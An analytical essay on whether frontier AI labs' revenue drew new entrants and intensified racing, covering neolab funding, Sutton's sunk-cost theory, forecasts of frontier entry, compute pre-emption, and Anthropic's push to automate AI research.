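The table lists well-known entrants in the order they started. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compiled the funding totals for Reflection AI, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs. The xAI figure comes from Cravath (2026), a law firm, and covers only one of xAI's funding rounds. Dean (2026) announced Discovery Loop's funding in *Our Seed Round*. The details about Yuyong, founded by a former head of Alibaba's Qwen models, come from 虎嗅网's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026). The second column combines the run rates of OpenAI and Anthropic at the time, as far as they are now known.

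| Entrant and start date | Leaders' run rate | Money raised | Backers include | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, March 2023 | Under $2 billion | $7.5 billion in one 2025 round | Elon Musk, venture funds | Large language models |
| Moonshot AI, March 2023 | Under $2 billion | Over $1 billion in one 2024 round | Alibaba | Large language models |
| DeepSeek, July 2023 | Under $2 billion | No outside money at the start | High-Flyer, its founder's hedge fund | Language models that are cheap to train |
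| Reflection AI, March 2024 | $2–7 billion | About $4.6 billion | Nvidia, Sequoia | Models that anyone can download |
| Safe Superintelligence, June 2024 | $2–7 billion | About $8 billion | Nvidia, venture funds | Secret research, with no products along the way |
| Thinking Machines, February 2025 | About $7 billion | Over $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia | Tools for adapting models, and a model of its own |
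| Ineffable Intelligence, late 2025 | $18–29 billion | $1.1 billion | Sequoia, Nvidia, Google, the British state | AI that learns from experience instead of human data |
| AMI Labs, late 2025 | $18–29 billion | About $1 billion | Venture funds | World models, which predict how surroundings change |
| Mirendil, around the start of 2026 | About $29 billion | $200 million | Andreessen Horowitz, Kleiner Perkins, Nvidia | AI that does AI research, for sale to others |
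| Yuyong, May 2026 | About $70 billion | About $220 million | Gaorong, HongShan, Tencent | Software agents and robots |
| Discovery Loop, August 2026 | Over $65 billion for Anthropic alone | $1.2 billion | Radical, Khosla, Alphabet | Automated research in AI and science |

Two other leading Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, are older than every company in the table. Zhipu started in 2019 and MiniMax in 2021, when nobody was earning much from language models.

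The table leaves out most neolabs and overrepresents those with famous founders or large funding rounds. It also includes companies that may never train a leading general model. For example, FutureSearch expects Discovery Loop to use mainly other companies' models, at least at first. Forecasters generally expect few entrants to reach the frontier.

### Did revenue bring them in?

The earliest entrants are the clearest evidence against the idea that revenue attracted new developers. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and xAI, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek all started within eight months, when the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was still below $2 billion. ChatGPT's popularity had shown that millions of people wanted such a product, and anyone who expected large sales in early 2023 was judging from the number of users rather than from any company's accounts. The technology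 was also well enough known for other teams to copy it.

Revenue could still explain why later entrants received so much money. According to Radical, venture funding for model developers other than the frontier labs was less than $1 billion a quarter until early 2024. It rose sharply when Safe Superintelligence raised its first $1 billion that year. In Radical's latest two quarters of data, neolabs raised about $13 billion a quarter. OpenAI and Anthropic together had raised only $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT, even though respected researchers ran both.

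The leaders' revenue may also have affected funding for companies founded too early to be responding to it. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion before Nvidia invested another $5 billion in July 2026, when the leaders were selling at least ten times as much as when the company was founded. A count of new companies would miss this effect because it makes existing challengers larger.

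Revenue and neolab funding both grew more than tenfold between early 2024 and 2026, but this is weak evidence that the revenue attracted the funding. Nvidia's sales also rose steeply in those years, and the models became far more capable. Investors impressed by the models would have behaved much like those impressed by the revenue.

The pattern helps distinguish between theories of how investors learn. If later milestones soon stop mattering, as in the worked example, the early revenue figures should have done the most to attract entrants. Funding instead sped up as revenue grew, which better fits Barbarino and Jovanovic's model, where optimism grows with sales. However, delays in venture funding could produce the same acceleration, and the amount invested doesn't show how many companies were founded.

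Investors give revenue some of the credit for the funding of new developers. Leonis argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that a research organization can become a very large business, and that a breakthrough can now win paying customers within months. Radical calls the two companies "existence proofs" that a new team can reach the frontier, and writes that venture capitalists cite them when deciding whether to invest. The leaders' success may therefore have raised investors' estimates of an entrant's chance of winning, whereas under the earlier theory it would have lowered them.

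Two successes only weakly support that inference, because the odds also depend on how many teams tried and failed, and both companies started before the field was crowded. Radical also has a reason to make the argument, since it co-led Discovery Loop's funding round and its report ends by inviting neolab founders to get in touch. Its account is good evidence of what investors tell each other, but it does little to show that they would not have invested if sales had been lower.

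### Other explanations

Many investors say openly that they are paying for the founder. 虎嗅网 lists nine Chinese and foreign AI companies founded in 2026 that reached a $1 billion valuation within six months. Only one, a maker of robotic hands, was profitable. Nearly all the others had no products or revenue, so vetting them mostly means reading the founder's résumé. Yuyong's founder, Lin Junyang, left Alibaba in March, registered the company in May and had a valuation of about $2 billion by August.

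Founders' fame explains who gets the money much better than it explains when they get it. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and Jeff Dean of Discovery Loop was famous among engineers long before that. But investors have only recently begun to offer such people a billion dollars to start a company. Something else must have made them willing to invest so much, and the revenue of companies run by AI researchers is a plausible cause.

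Cheap capital alone is a weak explanation for the money going to AI developers, because it should have helped every industry. Investors favored AI, which according to Cravath received about 48% of the world's venture investment in 2025, nearly double the 2024 level, and 65% in the United States. S&P Global (2026) describes venture money as split between huge rounds for a few developers of general models and small ones for specialists in fields such as law or coding, with companies in the middle struggling. One would expect this if investors believe, as many did in the dot-com era, that only giants can survive.

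Government support does little to explain the neolabs in California, but state policy matters more in Britain and China. The British government's Sovereign AI fund owns part of Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind, runs from London. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so a local developer can enter without having to beat them at home. Their revenue elsewhere is evidence of a large Chinese market that someone else will have to serve.

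Some founders also think that language models are the wrong method. Silver and LeCun held such views long before the boom, so their beliefs can't explain why investors agreed in 2025. Investors can back a neolab without expecting language models to stop improving. FutureSearch disagrees, arguing that OpenAI or Anthropic would build superintelligence first if the models kept improving. But Mirendil and Discovery Loop are betting that AI will soon speed up its own development, and so is Noeri, a company run by Stanford professors that raised $110 million in November (Dina (2026), in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). An investor may also accept a very small chance of success if the prize is large enough.

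Revenue and doubts about language models could together encourage investment in new developers. Sales show that customers will pay for AI, and a different method gives investors a reason to think that experience won't protect the leaders. In the entry rule, revenue then raises the chance that the market is large without greatly reducing the entrant's chance of winning.

### Copying the leaders or avoiding them

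If revenue attracts entrants by showing what sells, they are likely to copy the highest-earning products, such as coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision. If entrants mainly see revenue as a sign that the leaders are strong, they are likely to avoid competing directly with those leaders.

The entrants in the table changed over time in a way that supports the second idea. The three from 2023 built general language models to compete with ChatGPT. Reflection AI began with coding agents but moved to models that anyone can download, which OpenAI and Anthropic mostly don't offer at the frontier. Nearly all the later companies chose a different method or customer. Safe Superintelligence doesn't intend to sell anything until it has built a safe superintelligence. Mirendil wants to sell AI that does AI research. The leading companies build such tools for themselves, but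 their terms of service forbid customers to use their models this way.

New developers that competed directly in coding struggled. Radical names Magic and Poolside as startups that the leaders overtook with their coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. PitchBook reported in 2025 that investors seeking above-average returns had moved from general models to reasoning software and robotics, where a company's private data can protect it from rivals.

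But someone who simply believed in another method would also avoid the leaders, so these choices cannot prove that revenue influenced them. Some of the new companies are also not so different from the leaders. Discovery Loop, like OpenAI and Anthropic, is trying to automate research. It has built its own coding software and says that its agents have completed more than 5,000 rounds of improvements to its models and systems.

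World models have earned very little so far, but World Labs and AMI Labs raised billions of dollars within a year to develop them. More founders then tried to raise money while investors were interested, according to The Information. One of them, Sherry Yang of One World AI, was seeking $100 million, and a former Nvidia researcher had asked investors for tens of millions within weeks of starting Dream Labs. These founders were responding to other startups' funding rather than to sales, which suggests that a wave of new companies can form without much revenue. The same pattern may account for part of the wider boom in AI startups.

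The timing and the entrants' choices suggest that revenue probably made the entry wave larger but did not start it. Revenue seems to have affected how much money challengers could raise more than whether their founders wanted to compete. These cases cannot show how large the effect was, because there is no comparable industry in which models improved just as quickly but revenue stayed secret.

Anthropic's prospectus and share sale should provide better evidence. Founders everywhere could read its accounts from October 26, 2026, but the offering enriched mainly its own employees and investors. If published accounts attract entrants, founders should come from many employers over the next year or two. If wealth matters more, an unusual number should come from Anthropic once its staff can sell their shares. Noeri and Discovery Loop announced their funding within six weeks of the prospectus, which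 is too soon to support either explanation, and Discovery Loop was already planning in September to raise about $1 billion.

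## Why few entrants reach the frontier

Far more companies build general AI models than build one of the best. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a sample in which developers released 30 large models in 2022, 121 in 2023, 168 in 2024 and 164 in 2025. The 2025 releases were as spread out as if about 20 developers had each released the same number. By these figures, a wave of entry followed ChatGPT and had leveled off by 2025, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue was still growing fast. Akimitsu calls all of these frontier models, using the term more broadly than for the world's few best.

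### Counting frontier developers

More developers meet a fixed standard every year because the technology soon advances beyond it. In 2020 only two models had used more than 10²³ operations in training, but developers released over 40 such models in 2023, according to Epoch AI. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ operations, from 12 developers including Nvidia, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. But the largest, xAI's Grok-3, had used 46 times that threshold, so passing it no longer put a company near the frontier.

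Far fewer developers are close to the current leader. The table lists those whose best model was within five points of the highest score on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. For scale, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about eight points apart.

| Date | Highest score | Developers within five points |
|---|---|---|
| End of August 2025 | 150.0 | OpenAI, xAI, Google, Alibaba |
| End of December 2025 | 154.2 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic |
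| May 2026 | 159.4 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta |

This count is rough, since each score has a margin of error of several points and Anthropic missed the August list by 0.3 of a point. Still, the number of developers near the top barely changed, while xAI and Alibaba dropped out and Anthropic and Meta came in. xAI is the only company on any of the lists that was founded after ChatGPT's release.

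The answer is similar for computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers and measures their computing in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and xAI 0.6 million.

The few companies at the top are close in performance. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes the leading models as nearly indistinguishable, and Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's scores, shows the record passing from one developer to another 12 times since March 2023. A leader can easily lose its place, but so far the new leader has usually been another established developer.

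### Why a larger market may not hold more companies

Most theories of competition predict that a larger market will support more companies. The economist John Sutton argued that this depends on how companies compete. If they respond to a larger market by spending more on quality, the cost of competing rises too, and the market may not support any more companies than before.

Suppose N equal companies share a market with yearly revenue S, and competition reduces each company's profit margin before development costs to 1/N. Ten companies, for example, would each keep a tenth of their sales. Each company sells S/N, so it earns S/N² before those costs. If developing a competitive product costs F a year, the market can support at most √(S/F) companies, rounded down.

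| Market revenue | Companies if development costs $1 billion | Development cost at 10% of market revenue | Companies at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 3 | $1 billion | 3 |
| $50 billion | 7 | $5 billion | 3 |
| $108 billion | 10 | $10.8 billion | 3 |

The last row uses the current combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. If the cost of development stays at $1 billion, revenue growth makes room for seven more companies. If the cost rises in proportion to revenue, there is still room for only the same three companies, and each spends almost 11 times as much on development. Revenue growth could therefore make AI developers race harder without bringing any new ones to the frontier.

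Costs rise in this way because an improvement that wins over 1% of customers is worth ten times as much in a market ten times as large. A company that keeps spending $1 billion while its rivals spend $10 billion ends up with a worse product. This holds only if spending more can improve the product and customers will switch to the better one. In a market for table salt, extra spending on quality would achieve little, and the second column of the table would be more accurate.

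Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* tests the theory on 20 food and drink markets in six countries. Advertising can make a product seem better, much as research makes it better. In industries with heavy advertising, even large countries had only a few big producers. *Testing for Endogenous Sunk Costs in the Retail Industry* applies the same idea to shops in Chile. Sutton's theory only sets a minimum for how concentrated a market will be, so it can't predict whether AI will have three frontier developers or six.

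Sunk costs can also keep companies in a market. *Sunk Costs and Concentration in Homogeneous Product Industries* found that, among 31 chemicals, those with higher sunk costs relative to running costs had more producers, after allowing for market size and the cost of entry. A producer that can't recover the cost of its plant has little to gain by closing it. But these chemicals differ little between producers, so the study doesn't directly test what happens when companies compete on quality.

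### What it costs to keep up

AI seems to meet Sutton's two conditions. More computing power generally produces better models, and customers switch quickly, as Anthropic's rise past OpenAI showed. It is less clear that development costs rise fully in proportion to revenue.

The cost of developing models is a better measure of what it takes to enter than total computing costs, because much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's computing answers customers' requests, and an entrant doesn't need that until it has customers. In 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training, almost as much as its revenue for the year, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. Its total spending on computing and infrastructure was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's computing costs have grown about fourfold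 a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. In 2025 it reportedly spent $16 billion on all computing, roughly half of it for research and development. Its computing costs for research and development therefore rose by about 60%, while its revenue run rate more than tripled. In the example above, a change of that size would make room for four companies instead of three. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, three times the 2025 figure, so costs may since have caught up with revenue.

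News reports often give the cost of a single training run, which understates the cost of entry. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, puts the most expensive run so far in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4's. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models took about 10% of its research computing in 2024. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that OpenAI never released. In an earlier study of several models, Epoch AI found that researchers' pay alone made up 29% to 49% of development costs.

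The leaders are also committing money years ahead. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion to build, and Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Safe Superintelligence has raised more than any other neolab that FutureSearch follows, but its total of about $8 billion is less than Anthropic spends on computing in three months.

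### Forecasts for six neolabs

FutureSearch has forecast when six neolabs will first have a frontier model. It counts a released model as frontier if it places in the top five of a recognized index, and a secret model if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that it is good enough. An index usually ranks models rather than companies, so one developer can hold several of the five places.

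| Neolab | Median date | 10% chance by | 90% chance by | Expected computing at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 | July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 | Never | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines | January 2032 | July 2028 | June 2041 | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 | Never | 0.16 gigawatts |
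| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 | Never | 0.21 gigawatts |
| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 | Never | 0.03 gigawatts |

"Never" means that FutureSearch gives the company at least a 10% chance of not getting there, for example because a larger company buys it first. OpenAI alone had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, more than FutureSearch expects these six companies to have combined at the end of 2028.

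The models released so far support FutureSearch's caution. Reflection's first model, Beam 1.0, came out in October 2026 and scored 30 on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, where fifth place required 54. Thinking Machines' two models score 25 and 26, according to FutureSearch. Xiaomi, an established company best known for its phones, has so far done better than either neolab, with a freely downloadable model that scores 46.

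The later dates partly reflect how FutureSearch defines success. A ranking based on text would not show whether AMI Labs' world models worked. Ineffable Intelligence could also make important discoveries long before it has a model that such rankings cover.

These forecasts still allow for new competition. Three of the six companies have at least an even chance of reaching the frontier by January 2032, and each of the others has at least a 10% chance, so the expected number of entrants by that date is about two. Two entrants would be a large change in a field of four or five frontier developers, unless others leave in the meantime. But they would arrive long after the revenue milestones that may have helped these companies raise money.

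### What helps followers

Getting slightly behind the frontier is much easier than reaching it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). An entrant can build on one of these instead of training its own model from scratch.

Followers also save money by learning from the leaders' experiments. A leader has to try many ideas to find the few that work, while a follower can read about the successful ones, hire people who know them or study the finished product. A follower can also use distillation, training its model on the answers of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that the Chinese developer MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

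If followers can skip experiments, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that this share was 23% at MiniMax, 12% at Zhipu and 10% at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the prediction, but it falls to about 12% without its video models, and Zhipu's is barely above OpenAI's. The gap in total spending is much larger. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Zhipu $216 million, compared with OpenAI's $5 billion. Yet the model that Zhipu released in April 2026 had about the same Epoch AI score as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. Zhipu's spending had probably risen by then, but following still seems likely to cost a small fraction of what leading does.

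Entrants can rent computing power instead of building data centers. At the end of 2025, the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Entrants may lose access to the rest, because the leaders can use their revenue to outbid them. If OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled their use every year while the total supply tripled, they would be using about 80% within five years. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026.

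Falling prices help followers less than they seem to. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A company that takes a year to match a leader's model can therefore run its own at a small fraction of the original cost, but if prices fall as fast as costs, it has to sell 13 times as much to earn the same revenue. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also found that while the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year, the newest models became three to 18 times more expensive to run.

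Chinese developers show how little a close follower may earn. According to Epoch AI, their models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. But China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Lower prices in China and foreign customers' distrust must explain part of this revenue difference, so it overstates how much a developer loses by being a few months late.

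### Mergers and withdrawals

The high cost of competing has also led some developers to merge or give up. Axios' *AI arms race approaches IPO reckoning* (2026) reported that this cost was pushing OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI toward the stock market. SpaceX, which Elon Musk also runs, absorbed xAI in February 2026. xAI lost nine of its 11 co-founders in the fallout from the merger, according to the AI blog Cross Entropy HQ.

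The combined company still develops xAI's Grok models, so the merger did not remove a competitor. But it has agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data center, Colossus 1, and part of another for up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025. An AI developer that falls behind can rent its chips to the leaders, while a chemical company can't easily find another use for a plant. Computing power is therefore less of a sunk cost than it appears, so entering is less risky and leaving is easier.

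Other companies have decided that a frontier model isn't worth developing. Apple agreed to pay about $1 billion a year to use Google's Gemini models in Siri, far less than the leaders spend on research. Inflection, one of the 12 developers that had passed 10²⁵ operations, largely stopped competing in 2024 after Microsoft hired most of its staff.

Some withdrawals are temporary. In the spring of 2026 Cross Entropy HQ declared that only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still building frontier models, partly because Meta had delayed its next one. In April Meta released Muse Spark, which put the company back within five points of the leader. A company with large profits from another business can pay for another attempt after falling behind, but a neolab that has spent its funding probably can't.

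### What a close follower can change

A follower can reduce the profit from being first by catching up quickly. Suppose a new model costs $5 billion to develop and earns an extra $1 billion a month until someone matches it. The developer gains $7 billion if its lead lasts 12 months but loses $1 billion if it lasts four. Epoch AI concluded in 2025 that a company with such a small lead would find it hard to keep its advantage without better models or better services around them.

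Followers can also win many users without earning much. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, according to Akimitsu. OpenRouter users probably care more about price than most customers, so the share elsewhere is likely lower. But the figure shows that a leader can't keep its prices high for tasks a cheaper model does well enough.

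Capabilities also spread beyond the leaders' control. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed models on tests of cyber skills, such as finding weaknesses in software. If a leader restricts who can use a dangerous capability, a follower may make something similar available to everyone within a year. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't recall it.

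## How established developers respond to a rival's revenue

Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, than a company would choose if it had no rivals. It can intensify even if no new company reaches the frontier, because established developers also learn from each other's sales. They can move staff and computing power to the products that sell best, order scarce computing capacity before a rival does, or put more of their own income into research. They might do any of these things for other reasons, so it is hard to tell how much a rival's revenue influences them.

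### Copying what sells

Anthropic's run rate grew from $4 billion in July 2025 to more than $9 billion in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Rivals knew roughly where the money came from. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers. Parekh credits Claude Code, a coding agent, and Claude Cowork, which does other office work. He says OpenAI followed with Codex and ChatGPT, Elon Musk's companies with Grok, Meta with Muse and Google with Gemini.

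Established developers can pursue smaller opportunities than newcomers can, because they already have models, researchers and computing power. In the earlier worked example, entry cost newcomers $5 billion, so a very strong leader kept them all out. An established developer that could enter the same market for an extra $1 billion would do so. Revenue that deters new companies may therefore attract existing ones.

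News of a rival's sales can also change how a developer divides its researchers between products. Suppose a developer has one team on chatbots and another on coding agents. Quadrupling either team doubles its product's revenue. If both products look equally lucrative, the developer earns most by splitting its researchers evenly. If a rival's sales convince it that coding is worth twice as much as it thought, it should put 80% of its researchers on coding. But if the rival also looks so strong that the developer expects to win only half as many coding customers, the two changes cancel out and an even split is still best.

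Moving people between products changes what a company works on, but doesn't necessarily make AI advance faster. Coding is an exception, because AI developers employ many programmers, and better coding agents help them build the next model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. OpenAI or Google might have built coding agents for their own use even if Anthropic's had earned little. OpenAI released a coding model, Codex, in 2021, before Anthropic sold anything.

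Anthropic's prospectus gave the most detailed evidence about its customers, but rivals could not read it until October 2026, too late to explain their move into coding. According to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), the prospectus showed that usage-based payments made up 83% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. These disclosures may still affect prices, since Parekh expects OpenAI to consider Anthropic's newly published margins when setting its own prices. However, Anthropic was already cutting prices before it published the prospectus.

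### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

SpaceX, which owns the Grok developer xAI, moved into coding by buying Cursor, which made a popular coding tool that let programmers choose between different companies' models. The table lists the main events beside the latest known figure for Anthropic's sales.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Anthropic's yearly sales pace |
|---|---|---|
| April | SpaceX and Cursor begin training models together, and SpaceX secures the right to buy Cursor | Over $30 billion |
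| June 16 | SpaceX announces the purchase for $60 billion | Over $47 billion |
| August 12 | They release Grok 4.6 | Over $65 billion |
| August 14 | SpaceX completes the purchase | Over $65 billion |
| By December 1 | SpaceX renames Cursor "Grok Build" | About $68 billion |

Bonifacic (2026), in *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion*, wrote that SpaceX wanted to improve xAI's capabilities. When Cursor (2026) announced that the deal was complete, it explained that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" (the chips that train and run AI models) and could build models that were stronger and cheaper to run. Each company had what the other was short of, computing power at SpaceX and coding customers at Cursor. Neither explanation mentions Anthropic's sales, though a company would rarely give a rival's success as its reason for a purchase.

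SpaceX's share sale explains the timing of the Cursor deal better than Anthropic's revenue does, because that revenue was rising throughout. TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026) reports that SpaceX announced the deal days after going public, when its shares had risen more than 56% above the offer price. If the two companies valued the shares at the market price, that rise cut the number of shares SpaceX had to hand over by more than a third. The high share price made $60 billion much easier to pay, though Anthropic's revenue may have helped make a coding company seem worth that much.

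Buying a company can also spoil part of what made it valuable. Ehsan (2026) writes in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that programmers had chosen Cursor partly because it seemed neutral between models. The product now carries one developer's brand, and its success could depend on whether a rival keeps supplying it with models.

### Buying computing before a rival does

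Chips and electricity for AI are scarce, so a developer that expects strong demand may order them early to stop a rival from getting them first. In a simple example, two developers want the same new data center, which costs $10 billion. Demand for AI next year is equally likely to be strong or weak. The data center is worth $20 billion to its owner if demand is strong and $2 billion if demand is weak. If demand is strong, a developer whose rival owns the data center loses $8 billion of business. If both try to buy it at the same time, each has an even chance of getting it.

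A developer with no rival would wait, because buying now has an expected gain of $1 billion, while waiting and buying only if demand is strong has an expected gain of $5 billion. When there is a rival, each developer's expected gain depends on what both of them do.

| | Rival waits | Rival tries to buy now |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | $0.5 billion | −$4 billion |
| **Developer tries to buy now** | $1 billion | −$1.5 billion |

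Each developer does better by trying to buy now than by waiting, whatever its rival does. So both try to buy now, and each can expect to lose $1.5 billion, although each would have gained $0.5 billion if both had waited.

Good news about demand can start such a rush. If the chance of strong demand were only 30%, each developer would do better to wait, whatever the other did, and could expect to gain $0.3 billion. A revenue milestone that raised the chance to 50% would make both try to buy immediately. Both would then be worse off than before the news, even though strong demand had become more likely. The rush depends on scarcity, because if two data centers were for sale, neither developer would have to fear being left without one.

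*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2 listed $895.4 billion of computing commitments. Parekh had counted about $800 billion in the October version, and the difference may come from new contracts or a wider definition. If Anthropic pays the $895 billion over ten years, it will spend about $90 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of $68 billion at its third-quarter pace.

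Much of this money will go to Anthropic's competitors. Huxiu puts the amounts at about $114.5 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Parekh lists another $161 billion for leasing Google-designed AI chips through the chip company Broadcom. If Google mainly wanted to slow Anthropic down, it could have kept more of this computing capacity for Gemini. SpaceX also rents data centers to Anthropic, even though its Grok competes with Claude. Developers with spare capacity evidently value the income, which makes it harder for anyone to shut out a rival that can pay.

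A company that expected its sales to keep growing would also order computing years ahead, even without rivals. Anthropic seems to have had too little computing, since it spent $5 billion on expensive short-term computing in the third quarter, according to Rijo. If it were buying mainly to keep computing from others, it should have had more than it could use. Avoiding another shortage is a good reason for it to sign long contracts, whether or not it wants to block OpenAI.

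There is better evidence that developers compete to raise money first. When Anthropic filed its confidential IPO draft in June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) reported that the first to go public would gain an immediate advantage in getting chips, data centers and talent. Fortune (2026) mentioned speculation that an early listing by Anthropic could make investors less interested in OpenAI, its less profitable rival. Google, which already had large profits, announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. Published revenue affects this competition because it helps investors decide which developer to fund.

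### Turning revenue into better models

Revenue can also pay for racing directly. A developer spends it on computing power, uses that to make better models, and earns more from them.

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year and spends half of it on research computing, and each dollar spent adds $2 to the next year's revenue. Its revenue doubles to $20 billion, then to $40 billion. A rival that starts with $5 billion and does the same also doubles its revenue every year. After two years it still earns half as much as the leader, although the difference has grown from $5 billion to $20 billion. The leader pulls further ahead in relative terms only if it gets more revenue from each dollar than its rival. If a dollar of research adds only $1 of revenue, both companies' growth falls to 50% a year.

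The rival can also make up the difference with investors' money. If it raised $2.5 billion, it could match the leader's spending in the first year and reach $15 billion in revenue instead of $10 billion. Anthropic did something similar until 2026, when its sales began to cover its computing bill.

Investors will probably still fund much of Anthropic's future spending. Parekh reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. It had therefore used less than $10 billion of outside money, while customers had paid it about $21 billion since the start of 2023. Most of the reserve was new, since financing had brought in $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Revenue of $16.3 billion in those six months probably helped future research more by attracting this capital than by paying for computing directly.

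### Automating research to stay ahead

A leader would get more from each dollar than its rivals if its models could do part of the research. At the extreme, an AI system could design and build its own successor without human help, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic uses "closing the loop" to describe a future stage in which its agents could build and train models themselves, with Claude continuously improving Claude.

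According to Mowshowitz, closing the loop is Anthropic's core business plan, and the company claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. His paraphrase is stronger than the passages that *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes, in which Anthropic tells investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", and warns that misbehaving models could undermine that work. A prospectus also has to cover many possible dangers, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so a warning about losing to rivals would show that Anthropic takes the possibility seriously, but not that it expects to lose.

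Critics think automated research is part of Anthropic's pitch to investors. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accuses the company of warning the public about the technology while boasting to prospective investors that it is a "competitive advantage". The institute campaigns against uncontrolled AI development and published this the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, so it had reason to put the case strongly.

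The institute's own history of Anthropic cites a leaked 2023 presentation in which the company offered investors a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". Anthropic therefore wanted to automate research before anyone had shown how much frontier models could earn, which makes it harder to blame rivals' revenue for that aim. Later revenue gave the company more money to pursue it.

The work is now moving quickly. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how the company changed its position on whether it had reached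 this point:

- In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures.
- On November 2, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On November 10, it told them that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

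AI does not explain all of this acceleration. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors caused the faster progress of 2025, though it thought its models had been key to sustaining that pace since then. The policy distinguishes the effect of automation from that of more staff or computing power, which revenue and investment can buy. It is therefore hard to know how much of the doubling comes from Claude and how much from a larger budget.

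Faster research at one company puts more pressure on the others. If a leader doubles its pace, a rival that needs four months to copy a new method falls behind by what used to be eight months of progress. Anthropic removed some details from METR's public findings because they "could accelerate other AI developers", but it regularly announces its revenue, so it apparently considers its methods more useful to competitors than its sales figures.

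### Other reasons to race

Rivals can usually judge a new model within days of its release, while its effect on revenue takes longer to appear. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter mainly to models that people disliked, such as Opus 4.7, and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, revenue is partly a delayed measure of how good a company's models are. A developer that watched only benchmarks and new models would then speed up at about the same times as one that watched only sales, though only the second would learn how much customers will pay for a particular ability.

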